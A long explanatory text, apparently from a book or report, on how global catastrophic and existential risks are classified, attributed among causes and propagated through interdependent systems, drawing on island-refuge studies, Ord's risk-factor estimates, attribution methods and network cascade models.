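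### Is exposure worth including?

Some people who study global catastrophes leave exposure out because everyone is exposed to risks on this scale by definition. Nathaniel Cooke, who reports this common objection in a 2024 introduction to disaster research, replies that the premise is sometimes false, as island refuges show. Cooke also argues that when everyone is exposed to a new danger, it makes sense to ask how that happened, because at some earlier time nobody was. Someone could have intervened at each step towards universal exposure.

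The reply about refuges is the better one. Saying that an existential pathogen reaches everyone "by definition" assumes the answer to the question that matters, which is whether this particular pathogen would reach everyone. Asking how a danger arose is also worthwhile, but it doesn't require the concept of exposure, because we can ask the same question about the hazard.

Even if refuges are rare, they justify a separate term in the framework because a few are enough to prevent extinction. They would be too minor to justify one if the framework dealt only with average death tolls. The case for the term is weakest for hazards like vacuum decay, which leave no refuge.

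Exposure also differs by hazard, so no place is safe from everything. Jehn and colleagues considered seven hazards, and New Zealand is well placed for a pandemic and for nuclear war. However, it has active volcanoes, lies in a zone where solar storms are more likely to damage power grids, and would be far from help if its infrastructure failed. Australia came up most often as resilient. Jehn and colleagues caution that a small group of researchers wrote many of the relevant papers and focused on these two countries, so other countries may be equally resilient but unstudied.

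### Boyd and Wilson on island refuges

In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2020) proposed ranking island states by how well they could protect human survival, and tried the method on 20 of them. A later ranking combined 14 factors, including education, military strength and health security. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Japan and Cuba ranked highest, according to Newswise.

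Boyd and Wilson then turned from pandemics to catastrophes that block sunlight. They started with the food each island nation produces per person and reduced it by the harvest losses that Xia and colleagues had modelled for nuclear wars of different sizes. An island passed if it could still supply 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly enough to avoid weight loss.

In the worst scenario, with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, five of 38 island nations passed: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. New Zealand's output fell from 9,569 kilocalories per person to 4,000, which would feed its own people and about four million more. Australia could feed an extra 85 million people. These figures come from a preprint, and peer review changed some slightly. In the mildest scenario, with five million tonnes of soot, only three more islands passed. Since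 that much soot would reduce most harvests only modestly, the other thirty presumably failed mainly because they already relied on imported food.

A country can grow enough food and still be unable to deliver it. Boyd and Wilson studied New Zealand in more detail to see how much of its economy depends on imported fuel. Food travels almost entirely by road, and just 1.2% of the country's vehicles were electric. Farm machinery and the ships that sail between the two main islands need diesel. The country also imports tyre rubber, lubricating oil and most spare parts. If trade stopped, trucks and machines would run out of fuel or break down, and shortages in one industry would cause failures in others. Boyd and Wilson thought New Zealand could fall back to something like eighteenth-century farming. They disagreed with Ord, who had written in *The Precipice* that it was hard to see why the country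 would not keep most of its technology and institutions.

The Middle East conflict of 2026 mildly strained the fuel supply. Radio New Zealand reported in *Morning Report live* (2026) that New Zealand had 51.5 days' worth of diesel in April, but only 17.5 days' worth was in the country and the rest was on ships. Some farmers were switching to crops that needed less fuel and using less fertiliser. The New Zealand Government's *Flexibility, adaptability key to Fuel Response Plan* (2026) set out rationing for a severe and prolonged shortage. Hospitals and emergency services would have priority. Food producers and freight companies would have no fixed cap, but would have to follow fuel-saving plans.

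The government also arranged a diesel reserve of about 90 million litres, and in October it extended the agreement to August 2027, according to the New Zealand Government's *Diesel reserve extended to maintain fuel security* (2026). The reserve would last about nine days at normal consumption. Rationing would make it last longer, but tanker deliveries might stop for years after a nuclear war. Boyd and Wilson have proposed a longer-term solution: making biodiesel from locally grown canola. They found that New Zealand could produce enough to run its farm machinery, the University of Otago reports.

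In a nuclear war, New Zealand would be less exposed than most countries to the bombs and the cold, but vulnerable to the loss of trade. Running out of diesel would not by itself cause extinction, since people lived on the islands for centuries without engines. It matters more for whether an industrial society would survive there and help others recover.

### Sorting catastrophes by what fails

Another way to look beyond the hazard is to start with what would fail. Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, describe each scenario by three components:

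- A critical system is anything whose disruption, past some limit, would greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. Examples range from the body's organs to the climate, the food supply and the electricity grid.
- A spread mechanism carries the damage around the world. It can be natural, like winds and ocean currents, or man-made, like air travel and the internet. It can also be something that copies itself, like a virus or a computer worm.
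- A failure of prevention or mitigation is the reason nobody stopped the damage. It might lie with one careless person, with an institution, or with governments that could not agree.

These correspond roughly to vulnerability, exposure and response. The hazard now only names the scenario and is no longer a category. Spread is a more useful idea than exposure for risks on this scale. A crop failure in one region is not a global catastrophe, so an analyst has to explain how it would become one and cannot assume that everyone is exposed.

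Avin and colleagues placed eight scenarios in a grid of critical systems and spread mechanisms. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars start in different ways, but all three can put sunlight-blocking material into the upper atmosphere, ruining harvests and causing mass starvation.

| | Asteroid impact | Super-eruption | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| What blocks the sunlight | Dust and soot | Sulphate droplets | Soot from burning cities |
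| How it spreads | High-altitude winds | High-altitude winds | High-altitude winds |
| What fails | Harvests | Harvests | Harvests |
| A possible failure of prevention | No means of deflecting the asteroid | No reserve of food or other way to produce it | Officials mistake a false alarm for an attack |

In a list like Ord's, asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear war are separate risks with separate remedies. Deflecting asteroids does nothing about volcanoes, and disarmament does nothing about either. Producing food without sunlight could help in all three cases, so a government that studied them one at a time would probably undervalue it. Avin and colleagues add that working against several risks doesn't automatically make a measure the best choice. The choice also depends on the measure's cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each catastrophe.

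An impact, an eruption and a war could each cause an existential catastrophe by dimming sunlight for years, so the probability of catastrophe from each depends partly on whether enough people could be fed during that time. If new research showed that they could, analysts should lower all three estimates, even though the chances of the events themselves had not changed.

Failures of prevention are harder to fit into a table. A pandemic might begin because a government neglected to monitor diseases in livestock, or because a laboratory accidentally released a pathogen. The accident might result from poor training, understaffing or weak international inspection. Each possibility splits the scenario into more cases, and Avin and colleagues did not attempt a full grid. They suggest using the empty squares of their smaller grid to look for dangers that nobody has studied, but accept that even a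 complete search could miss some.

### Hazards with escalation potential

A study for UNDRR and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, asked experts which hazards could grow into global or existential catastrophes. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, started with 302 hazards that the two organisations had already catalogued, from floods and pesticides to cyberattacks. They surveyed specialists in the different types of hazard and used 254 responses. For each hazard, they calculated how many of the experts who gave an answer thought it could escalate:

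agreement = yes answers ÷ (yes answers + no answers)

Stauffer and colleagues selected the ten hazards with the highest share of yes answers from experts, excluding any hazard with fewer than five responses. All 26 experts who answered on international armed conflict said yes, compared with 38 of 77 (49%) on flash floods.

| Type | Hazards selected |
|---|---|
| Geological | Gases and fine droplets from volcanic eruptions |
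| Biological | Pandemics that kill many people; microbes that resist drugs; harmful algal blooms |
| Technological | Nuclear weapons and the winter they could cause; radioactive materials; breakdowns of infrastructure; failures of the "internet of things" (everyday devices connected to the internet) and attacks on it |
| Social | Armed conflict between states; environmental damage from conflict |

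Respondents also pointed out that climate change and AI were missing from the catalogue. Stauffer and colleagues added both as drivers that can create or worsen many other hazards, rather than as an eleventh and twelfth hazard.

The ten hazards surprisingly include harmful algal blooms, which poison shellfish and kill fish, but not asteroids, although the catalogue covers objects from space. The scoring method may explain this. A hazard would score 100% if only five experts assessed it and all said it could escalate, ahead of one for which 95 out of 100 experts said so. The score also doesn't account for how likely escalation is or how many people would die. Stauffer and colleagues say that the list is neither a ranking nor complete.

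Several of the ten headings also overlap. A nuclear war would be an armed conflict, would release radiation and could cause a nuclear winter, so it falls under at least three of them. An analyst who added up the headings' probabilities would therefore count nuclear war more than once. Kaplan and Garrick's categories avoid this problem because they are mutually exclusive.

Stauffer and colleagues write that the results fit the idea that combinations of hazards and vulnerabilities, not single hazards, would lead to global and existential catastrophes. The agreement scores are weak evidence for this idea because experts gave opinions about one hazard at a time, and the study assumed from the start that a hazard escalates by meeting matching vulnerabilities and exposures. An expert who expected a pathogen to kill everyone directly would have answered yes, and so would one who expected it to make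 the food system collapse first.

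## Direct risks, indirect risks and risk factors

Researchers call an existential risk "direct" in at least three senses. They may mean that few steps separate the hazard from the outcome, that the hazard itself kills everyone, or that the risk is the catastrophe rather than something that makes a catastrophe more likely. A risk can be direct in one sense and indirect in another, so two people can agree about how a nuclear war would unfold and still disagree about whether it is a direct risk.

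### Three meanings of "direct"

The number of steps in a causal chain is an unreliable guide to whether a risk is direct, because it depends on how finely somebody describes the chain. "The war starved everyone" has one step. "The bombs set cities on fire, the smoke blocked the sun, the harvests failed and everyone starved" describes the same event in four. Whether the chain needs a second failure from outside matters more. If the smoke alone would ruin the harvests, and the lost harvests alone would starve everyone, then the war was enough by itself.

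Whether a hazard is "enough by itself" also depends on the baseline. If a war starved everyone, the world's small food reserves would be part of the reason. One workable rule is to take the world as it normally is, including those small reserves, and count only something that makes it worse as a second failure. By this rule, the war would count as direct. Liu and colleagues treat missing defences as vulnerabilities in their own right, so they could reasonably describe the same war as a hazard interacting with a neglected food supply. Some of the disagreement about P(direct | E) is therefore about where to set the baseline, not about what would happen.

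A hazard can also lead to extinction without killing everyone, if it destroys what the survivors need to stay alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also stresses that collapse and extinction are separate outcomes. So a war might directly cause collapse but only indirectly cause extinction, if the survivors later died of something they could otherwise have withstood.

Ord distinguishes existential catastrophes from existential risk factors. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) restates his definition of these factors, which include situations and events that raise the probability of an existential catastrophe, or weaken people's ability to respond to one, without necessarily being existential risks themselves. Safety engineers make a similar distinction. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) lists competitive pressure, safety culture and audits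 among the indirect factors that affect whether a system fails.

Loose use of "risk" adds to the confusion. As *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) points out, writers also use the word for the cause of an unwanted event. Someone who calls climate change an existential risk could mean that warming might end civilisation by itself, or only that it might help something else to do so.

### Great-power war as a risk factor

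Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers, the world's most powerful countries. In *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview, he imagined a button that would make such a war impossible for the next century. He guessed that pressing it would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. In general, for a factor F:

contribution of F = P(E) − P(E if someone removes F)

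A tenth of Ord's one-in-six estimate is one in sixty, or about 1.7 percentage points. That is about 17 times his estimate for nuclear war and 170 times his estimate for all natural risks together.

Much of this contribution comes from the way the threat of war increases other dangers. Ord expects that without this threat, countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. In his 2024 talk, he also said that his original estimate for nuclear war was not higher partly because there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with existing arsenals to human extinction.

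The Cold War shows that tension between great powers can be dangerous even when they don't fight each other. According to *Great power conflict*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the world had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and more than 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty against them in 1972, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. Decision-makers were also more likely to see false alarms as hostile when tension was high.

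80,000 Hours puts the chance that a great-power war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. Ord's estimate of 1.7% falls inside this range, but the two aren't directly comparable because Ord's also includes cases in which conflict contributes to some other disaster, for example by ending the cooperation that would have stopped someone from releasing a dangerous AI system.

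The size of a risk factor depends heavily on the size of the risks it makes worse. Ord considered a one-in-20 chance of extreme climate change that would multiply the risk from natural pandemics by ten. Since he puts the pandemic risk at only 0.01%, this would add 0.05 × 0.09%, or 0.0045%. He also suggested that the ordinary strain climate change puts on governments might raise the largest risks by a tenth. Raising a 10% risk from AI to 11% would add one percentage point, over 200 times as much. These were rough calculations, and his guess for climate change as a risk factor was between 0.1% and 1%.

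Ord called the concept of a risk factor dangerous as well as useful. Education and many other good things probably reduce existential risk a little, so people could use the concept to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. Even a large risk factor may be a poor priority if so many things affect it that one person can barely change it.

### The last survivor and the double disaster

Futerman doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between direct and indirect risks. If a nuclear war killed everyone except one person, who then tripped on a rock and fell off a cliff, it would be unclear whether the war or the rock was the direct risk.

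If "direct" meant "last in the chain", the rock would be the direct cause of extinction in Futerman's example. But the war had already made extinction certain, because one person cannot continue the species, and the fall affected only when humanity ended. Futerman accepted that the example was absurd for this reason, but he thought the general point stood, since few hazards would kill the very last person.

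The point is stronger when there are more survivors. Suppose the war leaves ten thousand people alive, and a drought kills the remaining population fifty years later. If the population would have died out even without the drought, the war was enough by itself. If it would have recovered, extinction required both the war and the drought. Classifying the catastrophe therefore depends on estimating the survivors' chances of recovery without the drought.

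In Futerman's other case, a deadly pandemic spreads through global trade. Governments restrict transport in response, and the restrictions combine with climate change to cause famines worldwide. Humanity could have survived either the pandemic or the famines alone, but not both. Futerman asked which was the direct risk.

This catastrophe came from interacting failures, so neither the pandemic nor climate change was its single direct cause. The case shows a weakness in lists like Ord's, which have a row for pandemics and a row for climate change but none for the combination. If the transport restrictions would have caused a fatal famine in any climate, though, the pandemic would have been enough by itself, through a long chain of events.

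The order of events doesn't show which event is the existential risk and which is a risk factor, either. The online essay *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* imagines a pandemic that devastates humanity and a war that then makes the collapse permanent, and asks whether the war is the existential risk because it happened last. If humanity would have recovered from either one alone, both were necessary for the permanent collapse, whichever came first.

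### Why contributions need not add up

Suppose the scenario in which the pandemic and the famine occur together carries a 0.1% risk of extinction, and neither could cause extinction alone. Preventing either one removes the whole 0.1%, so by Ord's measure each contributes 0.1%. The contributions sum to 0.2%, twice the actual risk. Both figures are correct, but their sum counts the same futures twice because there are two ways to prevent them. Ord said in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues that once somebody has eliminated one factor, eliminating another may reduce risk by less than its measured contribution. In this example, eliminating the second factor would not reduce the risk any further.

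Contributions can also sum to less than the total. If the human-caused risks Ord estimates are independent, their combined probability is about 18%. Removing the 10% risk from AI would lower that by only about nine percentage points, because in some futures another catastrophe would have happened anyway.

Ord borrowed the idea of risk factors from research on the global burden of disease, which has the same problem. Smoking, inactivity and a poor diet may together cause a heart attack that none of them would have caused alone. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* explains that researchers attribute such a case to all three, so the percentages of a disease attributed to each factor can add up to more than 100%. Having several contributing causes also gives doctors several ways to prevent the same heart attack.

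Percentages attributed to separate causes can also add up to too much when the causes share no cases. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk of cancer, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both. A standard formula, applied to each exposure separately, attributes 16.7% and 37.5% of cancers to them. These figures total 54.2%, but removing both exposures would prevent only about 44% of cancers, because each calculation leaves the other exposure's extra cancers out of the total. As shares of all cancers, the figures are 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to the correct total. An analyst whose percentages add up to too much should check the denominators before concluding that the causes interact.

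Overlap is a bigger problem when researchers want to divide a disease among its causes than when they want to prevent it. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes reports that attribute about 25% of breast cancer to the main known risk factors, which some people took to mean that the other 75% was unexplained. But an undiscovered gene might cause cancer only in combination with a known factor, and it would then help to explain the 25% too.

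### Splitting the risk

Game theorists have a method for dividing a total so that the shares always add up. To find the Shapley value of a cause, an analyst adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much that cause adds. For two causes A and B, where v is the risk when only the causes in brackets are present:

share of A = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

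In the example, v is 0.1% when both causes are present and zero otherwise, so the pandemic and the famine get 0.05% each. If the pandemic alone carried a 0.04% risk and the total stayed at 0.1%, the split would be unequal, with 0.07% for the pandemic and 0.03% for the famine.

*Shapley values* (2019) uses two donors to show why this can matter. If Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to the same project, they produce 15 units of benefit, none of which would happen without both gifts. If they fund separate projects, each produces 10 units, for a total of 20. Donors who count only the difference their own gift makes would each credit themselves with 15 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so they would choose the joint project even though it produces less in total. Shapley values split the joint project's benefit into 7.5 units each, so donors who used them would choose the separate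 projects.

An equal split of the risk doesn't help a government decide what to prevent. Stopping the pandemic would remove the whole 0.1% risk, not 0.05%, and if it cost half as much as stopping the famine, that would be reason enough to choose it. The shares also depend on how an analyst counts the causes. If the release of the pathogen and its spread through trade count as two necessary causes, each of the three causes gets a third of the risk, and the famine's share falls from a half to a third although nothing about the famine has changed.

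*Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) instead divides the total according to the order of the causes. When two causes are harmful only together, the one added second accounts for all of the risk. For example, if an analyst adds the pandemic first, the famine accounts for all of it.

A better approach for existential risk is to assign weight to a combination of causes as a whole. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* uses "causal pies", which are sets of causes that together are enough to produce a disease. It assigns weights to classes of pies, and these weights sum to 100%. The table compares the four methods.

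| Method | Pandemic | Famine | The two together | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one cause | 0.1% | 0.1% | – | 0.2% |
| Shapley value | 0.05% | 0.05% | – | 0.1% |
| Add in order, pandemic first | 0% | 0.1% | – | 0.1% |
| Count combinations | – | – | 0.1% | 0.1% |

P(direct | E) also includes combinations. Each scenario is either direct or interacting, so the probabilities of the two types must add up to one, even though the contributions of individual causes need not.

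### Are risks and risk factors really different?

The essay that imagined a pandemic followed by a war, *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, argues that there may be no meaningful difference between the two categories. If Y makes X more probable, then X makes Y more probable, because both statements are equivalent to a third:

P(X | Y) > P(X) ⇔ P(X and Y) > P(X) × P(Y) ⇔ P(Y | X) > P(Y)

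This is correct whenever both events have a nonzero probability. If wars make engineered pandemics more likely, then news of an engineered pandemic should also make people think a war more likely. The mathematics alone doesn't determine that the war is the risk factor and the pandemic is the risk. The essay adds that one danger can be both a risk and a risk factor. Climate change might make the Earth unable to support complex societies, or it might only make those societies more vulnerable to something else.

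A commenter replied that the problem comes from expressing causes as probabilities, citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl's idea that causation is about what happens when someone intervenes. Governments build more bomb shelters when they fear war, so a country with many shelters is more likely to go to war, but demolishing the shelters would not prevent it. Ord's button is an intervention in Pearl's sense. Preventing war could prevent many engineered pandemics even if preventing the pandemics did little to stop wars, so war and engineered pandemics are not interchangeable even though the formula is symmetric.

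The commenter also thought the labels "risk" and "risk factor" depend on what a person is trying to change. Someone who works on biosecurity treats great-power conflict as an outside factor, while someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan treats bioterrorism as one. So the essay is right that the labels don't sort events into two fixed kinds, but they still help people decide what to work on.

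80,000 Hours compares working to reduce great-power conflict with working on a specific risk. It identifies five routes from such conflict to existential catastrophe: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future technologies. Reducing tension could make all five less dangerous, but 80,000 Hours guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk by that amount. Work that affects five risks but is ten times harder does half as much good for the same effort, so 80,000 Hours advises most people to choose a specific risk. It admits that this calculation is very rough. The calculation works only if the five routes are about equally dangerous and depend equally on conflict, which is unlikely.

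### What "the largest existential risk" can mean

*Existential Risk is a single category* argues that it is a mistake to look for the primary cause of the end of the world, because definitions of existential risk don't mention causes. That seems too strong. People can sensibly ask which risk is the largest, but they need to say which of these they mean:

- The hazard most likely to cause an existential catastrophe by itself. On Ord's estimates this is AI.
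- The hazard or factor whose removal would lower total risk the most. On his estimates this is also AI, while great-power war ranks below engineered pandemics but well above climate change.
- The danger that an extra year of work would reduce the most. Ord's estimates cannot answer this, because they don't show how hard each danger is to reduce. *A critique of The Precipice* faults the book for making little attempt to find out.

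The same critique gives the example of one person who puts AI first because its probability is highest, and another who puts nuclear war first because it could happen sooner and would leave humanity less able to withstand other dangers. According to the critique, the book has no rule for settling this disagreement. Ord's button settles part of it by measuring both direct and indirect effects by how much total risk would fall, but it doesn't account for which danger comes sooner.

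If the only existential danger in the world were the pandemic and famine that kill only in combination, no hazard would pose a direct risk. The pandemic and the famine would each still contribute the full 0.1% risk, so it would make sense to work on whichever was easier to prevent.

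## How failures spread through complex systems

A pandemic and a famine that kill only in combination are two failures, but a real disaster could involve dozens because food, power, finance and trade depend on one another in so many ways. A cascade is a sequence in which one failure triggers others. Systemic risk is the danger that a whole system fails because its parts depend on one another. Physicists, sociologists and engineers have modeled how cascades start and how far they spread. Their models explain how a small shock can do enormous damage, but most leave out what people do to stop a cascade.

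### Complex and complicated systems

A system can be complicated without being complex. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, give the example of a jet engine. It has thousands of parts, but an engineer who knows the parts and how they fit together can predict what the engine will do. In a complex system, the behaviour of the whole depends on interactions that nobody can work out by studying the parts separately. Economies and food systems are also adaptive, meaning that their parts change their behaviour in response to one another. For example, if one bank fails, depositors at other banks may rush to withdraw their money.

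Interactions also affect how often extreme events happen. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (2019) explains that when the parts of a system vary independently, their variations mostly cancel out and the total follows a bell curve, on which very large deviations almost never occur. When the parts influence one another, the distribution can have a "fat tail", meaning that extreme events are rare but not negligible. Wealth has a fat tail, and several people own more than a million times the average, whereas height has a thin tail and nobody on record has been twice as tall as the average person. An analyst who fits a bell curve to fat-tailed data can therefore vastly underestimate the chance of a disaster.

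### Feedback, tipping points and resilience

Feedback occurs when the effects of a change in a system act back on that change. Stabilising feedback reduces the change. If the price of wheat rises, for example, farmers plant more and the price comes down. Destabilising feedback makes the change grow. If governments respond to the high price by banning exports, less wheat reaches the world market, the price rises further and more governments impose bans. Engineers call these "negative" and "positive" feedback respectively, but positive feedback can be harmful, as it is here.

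Researchers often picture a system as a ball in a valley. The ball's position represents the system's state, and the slopes represent stabilising feedback, which returns the ball to the bottom after a small push. A larger push may send it over a hilltop, where destabilising feedback rolls it down into another valley. The hilltop is a tipping point, a threshold past which a small change causes a large, self-sustaining shift that is hard to reverse.

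One of the simplest equations with this behaviour is:

rate of change of x = x − x³ + s

Here x is the position of the ball and s is a constant stress on the system. With no stress, there are valleys at −1 and +1 and a hilltop at 0. The valley at −1 represents a working society and the one at +1 a collapsed society. A shock has to push the ball by more than 1 to cause a collapse. If s rises to 0.3, the bottom of the first valley moves only a little, to −0.79, but the hilltop moves to −0.34, so a push of 0.45 is enough. At about 0.385 the first valley disappears, and the ball rolls into the second without a shock. Reducing the stress to 0.3 doesn't bring the ball back, because the second valley remains until the stress falls below −0.385.

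Resilience, in this picture, is the largest push the system can withstand. It more than halved when the stress rose to 0.3, although the society's state had hardly changed. Someone who watched only measures of that state, such as a country's income or food supply, would have had little warning.

Ecologists also define resilience more broadly, as the capacity to absorb a disturbance and reorganise while continuing to work in essentially the same way. This definition allows for people changing the landscape while the ball is moving, for example by rationing food or building a new port. Arnscheidt and colleagues call the picture of the ball a vast oversimplification. They add that a shock can grow without a tipping point, as when two simultaneous disasters do more damage than they would have done separately.

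### How far a chain of failures goes

The simplest model of a cascade has one number, R, the average number of further failures that each failure triggers. One failure leads to R failures in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

| R | Expected total failures | Chance that the first failure triggers no others |
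|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

The last column is based on a Poisson distribution, in which the number of further failures that each failure triggers varies randomly around an average of R. Raising R by a tenth, from 0.9 to 0.99, makes the expected damage ten times larger. The extra damage comes from a few very long cascades. The outcome of a typical failure barely changes, since more than a third of failures still trigger no others.

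If R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can keep growing until nothing is left to fail. It may still die out early by chance, as about 42% of cascades do when R is 1.5.

The model's main weakness is that R stays the same throughout. In an epidemic, where the "failures" are infections, R falls as people become immune or stay at home. R can rise during a disaster if repair crews have more broken equipment than they can handle.

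### Watts's threshold model

Whether one part of a system fails often depends on how many of its neighbours have already failed. A factory may carry on after losing one supplier but close after losing three. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) applies this idea to a network of points, or nodes, joined at random. Watts was thinking mainly of people who copy one another's decisions, but noted that the model belongs to the same family as models of power grid failures.

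Every node starts in the same state. One changes at random, and each of the others changes once the share of its neighbours that have changed reaches a threshold. Suppose "changing" means failing and the threshold is 18%. A node with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%. A node with six neighbours can withstand one failure, because one in six is under 17%. Watts called nodes that a single neighbour can topple "vulnerable". He showed that a small shock can spread through a very large network only if vulnerable nodes form a connected group that extends across it. This happens when:

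Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z

In this formula, pₖ is the share of nodes with k neighbours, ρₖ is the chance that such a node is vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. Dividing the left side by z gives R, the average number of vulnerable nodes that each failure topples early in the cascade. The condition therefore holds when R is above 1.

With an 18% threshold, large cascades occurred only when nodes had between about one and six neighbours on average. Below that range, the network was too fragmented for a failure to spread far, and above it, most nodes had too many neighbours for one failure among them to make them fail. Watts ran 1,000 trials just below the upper limit. The cascade stayed small in 999 of them and spread to essentially the whole network in the other, although the initial shock was no different. Such a network would look very safe to anyone who judged it by its past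 failures.

Adding links beyond the upper limit made large cascades disappear, so more connections did not always mean more danger. Networks whose nodes had varied thresholds were more prone to large cascades. Networks with a few highly connected hubs were less prone to them, unless the initial shock hit a hub.

In Watts's model, a failed node never recovers, a rule that *Control of cascading failures using protective measures* also describes. The model also doesn't include people finding new suppliers or cutting links to protect themselves. Watts added that there was too little data on the sizes of real cascades to tell which systems, if any, behave like the model.

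### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need communications equipment to control them, and that equipment needs electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models two networks that depend on each other in this way. Each node in network A depends on one node in network B, and vice versa, so if either fails, its partner fails too.

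The cascade begins when some nodes in A fail at random, causing their partners in B to fail. The losses split A into clusters. Buldyrev and colleagues assume that only the largest cluster still works, so every node cut off from it fails, along with its partner. Those failures split B, which cuts off more nodes there, and their partners in A also fail. The process continues until no more nodes fail.

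Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per node, and m the share still working at the end. For networks with links placed at random:

one network: m = p(1 − e^(−km))

two dependent networks: m = p(1 − e^(−km))²

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the working cluster. With two networks the term is squared, because a node needs such a link in its own network and its partner needs one in the other. When m is small, squaring makes the right-hand side much smaller than m, so a small working cluster cannot sustain itself, and the system ends up with either a large working cluster or no working cluster at all.

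| With four links per node | One network | Two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial loss that destroys the system | 75% of nodes | 39% of nodes |
| Share working just before that point | Close to 0% | 31% |
| Share working just after it | 0% | 0% |

*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, also contrasts the gradual breakdown of a single network with the abrupt collapse of interdependent ones. Buldyrev and colleagues wrote that losing a very small fraction of nodes can destroy two interdependent networks, but this is true only when the networks are sparse. Losing about 2% of nodes is enough when each node has an average of 2.5 links, but it takes 39% when the average is four. They also found that hubs, which protect a single network against random failures, make two dependent networks more fragile, because a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected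 node in the other.

They illustrated the process with the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003. According to Johnson, of the Glasgow Accident Analysis Group, it began with a fault in the Swiss transmission system, affected more than 56 million people and trapped 30,000 on trains. But for many customers, the disruption lasted no more than 48 hours. Engineers restarted the grid, which the model doesn't allow for. The model also leaves out backup batteries and treats every small cluster as useless, though a hospital with its own generator can keep working after the grid around it fails.

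Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested how much these omissions matter. They used a model of the Polish power grid that followed the physics of electricity. When a line fails, its current shifts to other lines, sometimes hundreds of miles away, which may then overload. They connected this grid to a communications network, made 5% of the nodes fail and varied the number of connections between the two networks.

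In two of Korkali and colleagues' three versions, more connections made the grid steadily more robust, whereas they had the opposite effect when the researchers ran a version of Buldyrev and colleagues' model. The grid became more robust because operators could use the communications network to find overloaded lines and reduce demand before the lines failed. More connections did harm only in the third version, where power equipment shut down as soon as it lost communication, a design the researchers considered unrealistic. However, without any communications network, the realistic grid was much more fragile than it appeared in a simple contagion model.

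### Why links absorb small shocks and transmit large ones

Suppose ten towns each grow their own food and can survive losing up to 20% of it. If one town's harvest fails completely and the towns don't trade, that town starves. If they share all their food equally, each loses 10% and everybody lives. Now suppose three harvests fail. Without trade, three towns starve and seven are unharmed. With equal sharing, each town loses 30%, and all ten starve.

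*An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* gives the example of 100 ladders, each with a one-in-ten chance of falling. If they stand separately, about ten fall, and the chance that all of them do is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Tying them together makes each ladder much steadier, but if one falls, they all fall. If the bundle has a 1% chance of falling, the expected number of fallen ladders drops from ten to one, while the chance of losing every ladder rises from practically zero to 1%. Tying the ladders together is therefore better for someone who wants to reduce average losses, but worse for someone who needs at least one ladder to remain standing.

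Unlike the ladders, the towns can stop sharing when the losses become too large. In the second case, stopping would save seven towns. But they would have to recognise the danger in time, and a town that stopped too early would cause a famine among neighbours who could otherwise have survived the shortage.

According to the same introduction, people tend to respond to a crisis by blaming the event that set it off and trying to prevent that event from recurring. But if the system is still unstable, something else will eventually trigger another crisis. The introduction also suggests that preventing every small failure can be harmful, because people learn from small failures what needs fixing.

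### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a similar conclusion about technology in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. As *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises, Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways their operators don't foresee. Coupling is tight when one event follows another too quickly or directly for anybody to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which further confused the operators they were meant to help.

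Perrow also thought that no way of organising the staff could solve the problem. Operators need the freedom to deal with surprises on the spot, which favours decentralised control. But tight coupling requires everyone to act together, which favours central control, and an organisation cannot fully have both.

The main objection is that some organisations run dangerous and complex systems for decades without a major accident. Researchers find that these "high-reliability organisations" put safety first, build in redundancy and rehearse emergencies. They avoid Perrow's dilemma by centralising goals and training while letting front-line staff make decisions.

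Williams and Yampolskiy describe work by Shrivastava and colleagues, who argue that the two sides overlook time. An accident may be inevitable in the long run but unlikely before the equipment is retired. A plant with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster each year has about a 0.4% chance of one over 40 years. Reliability can also decay as staff take shortcuts that seem harmless and their habits slowly depart from the written procedures. They are then unprepared when an emergency requires close coordination.

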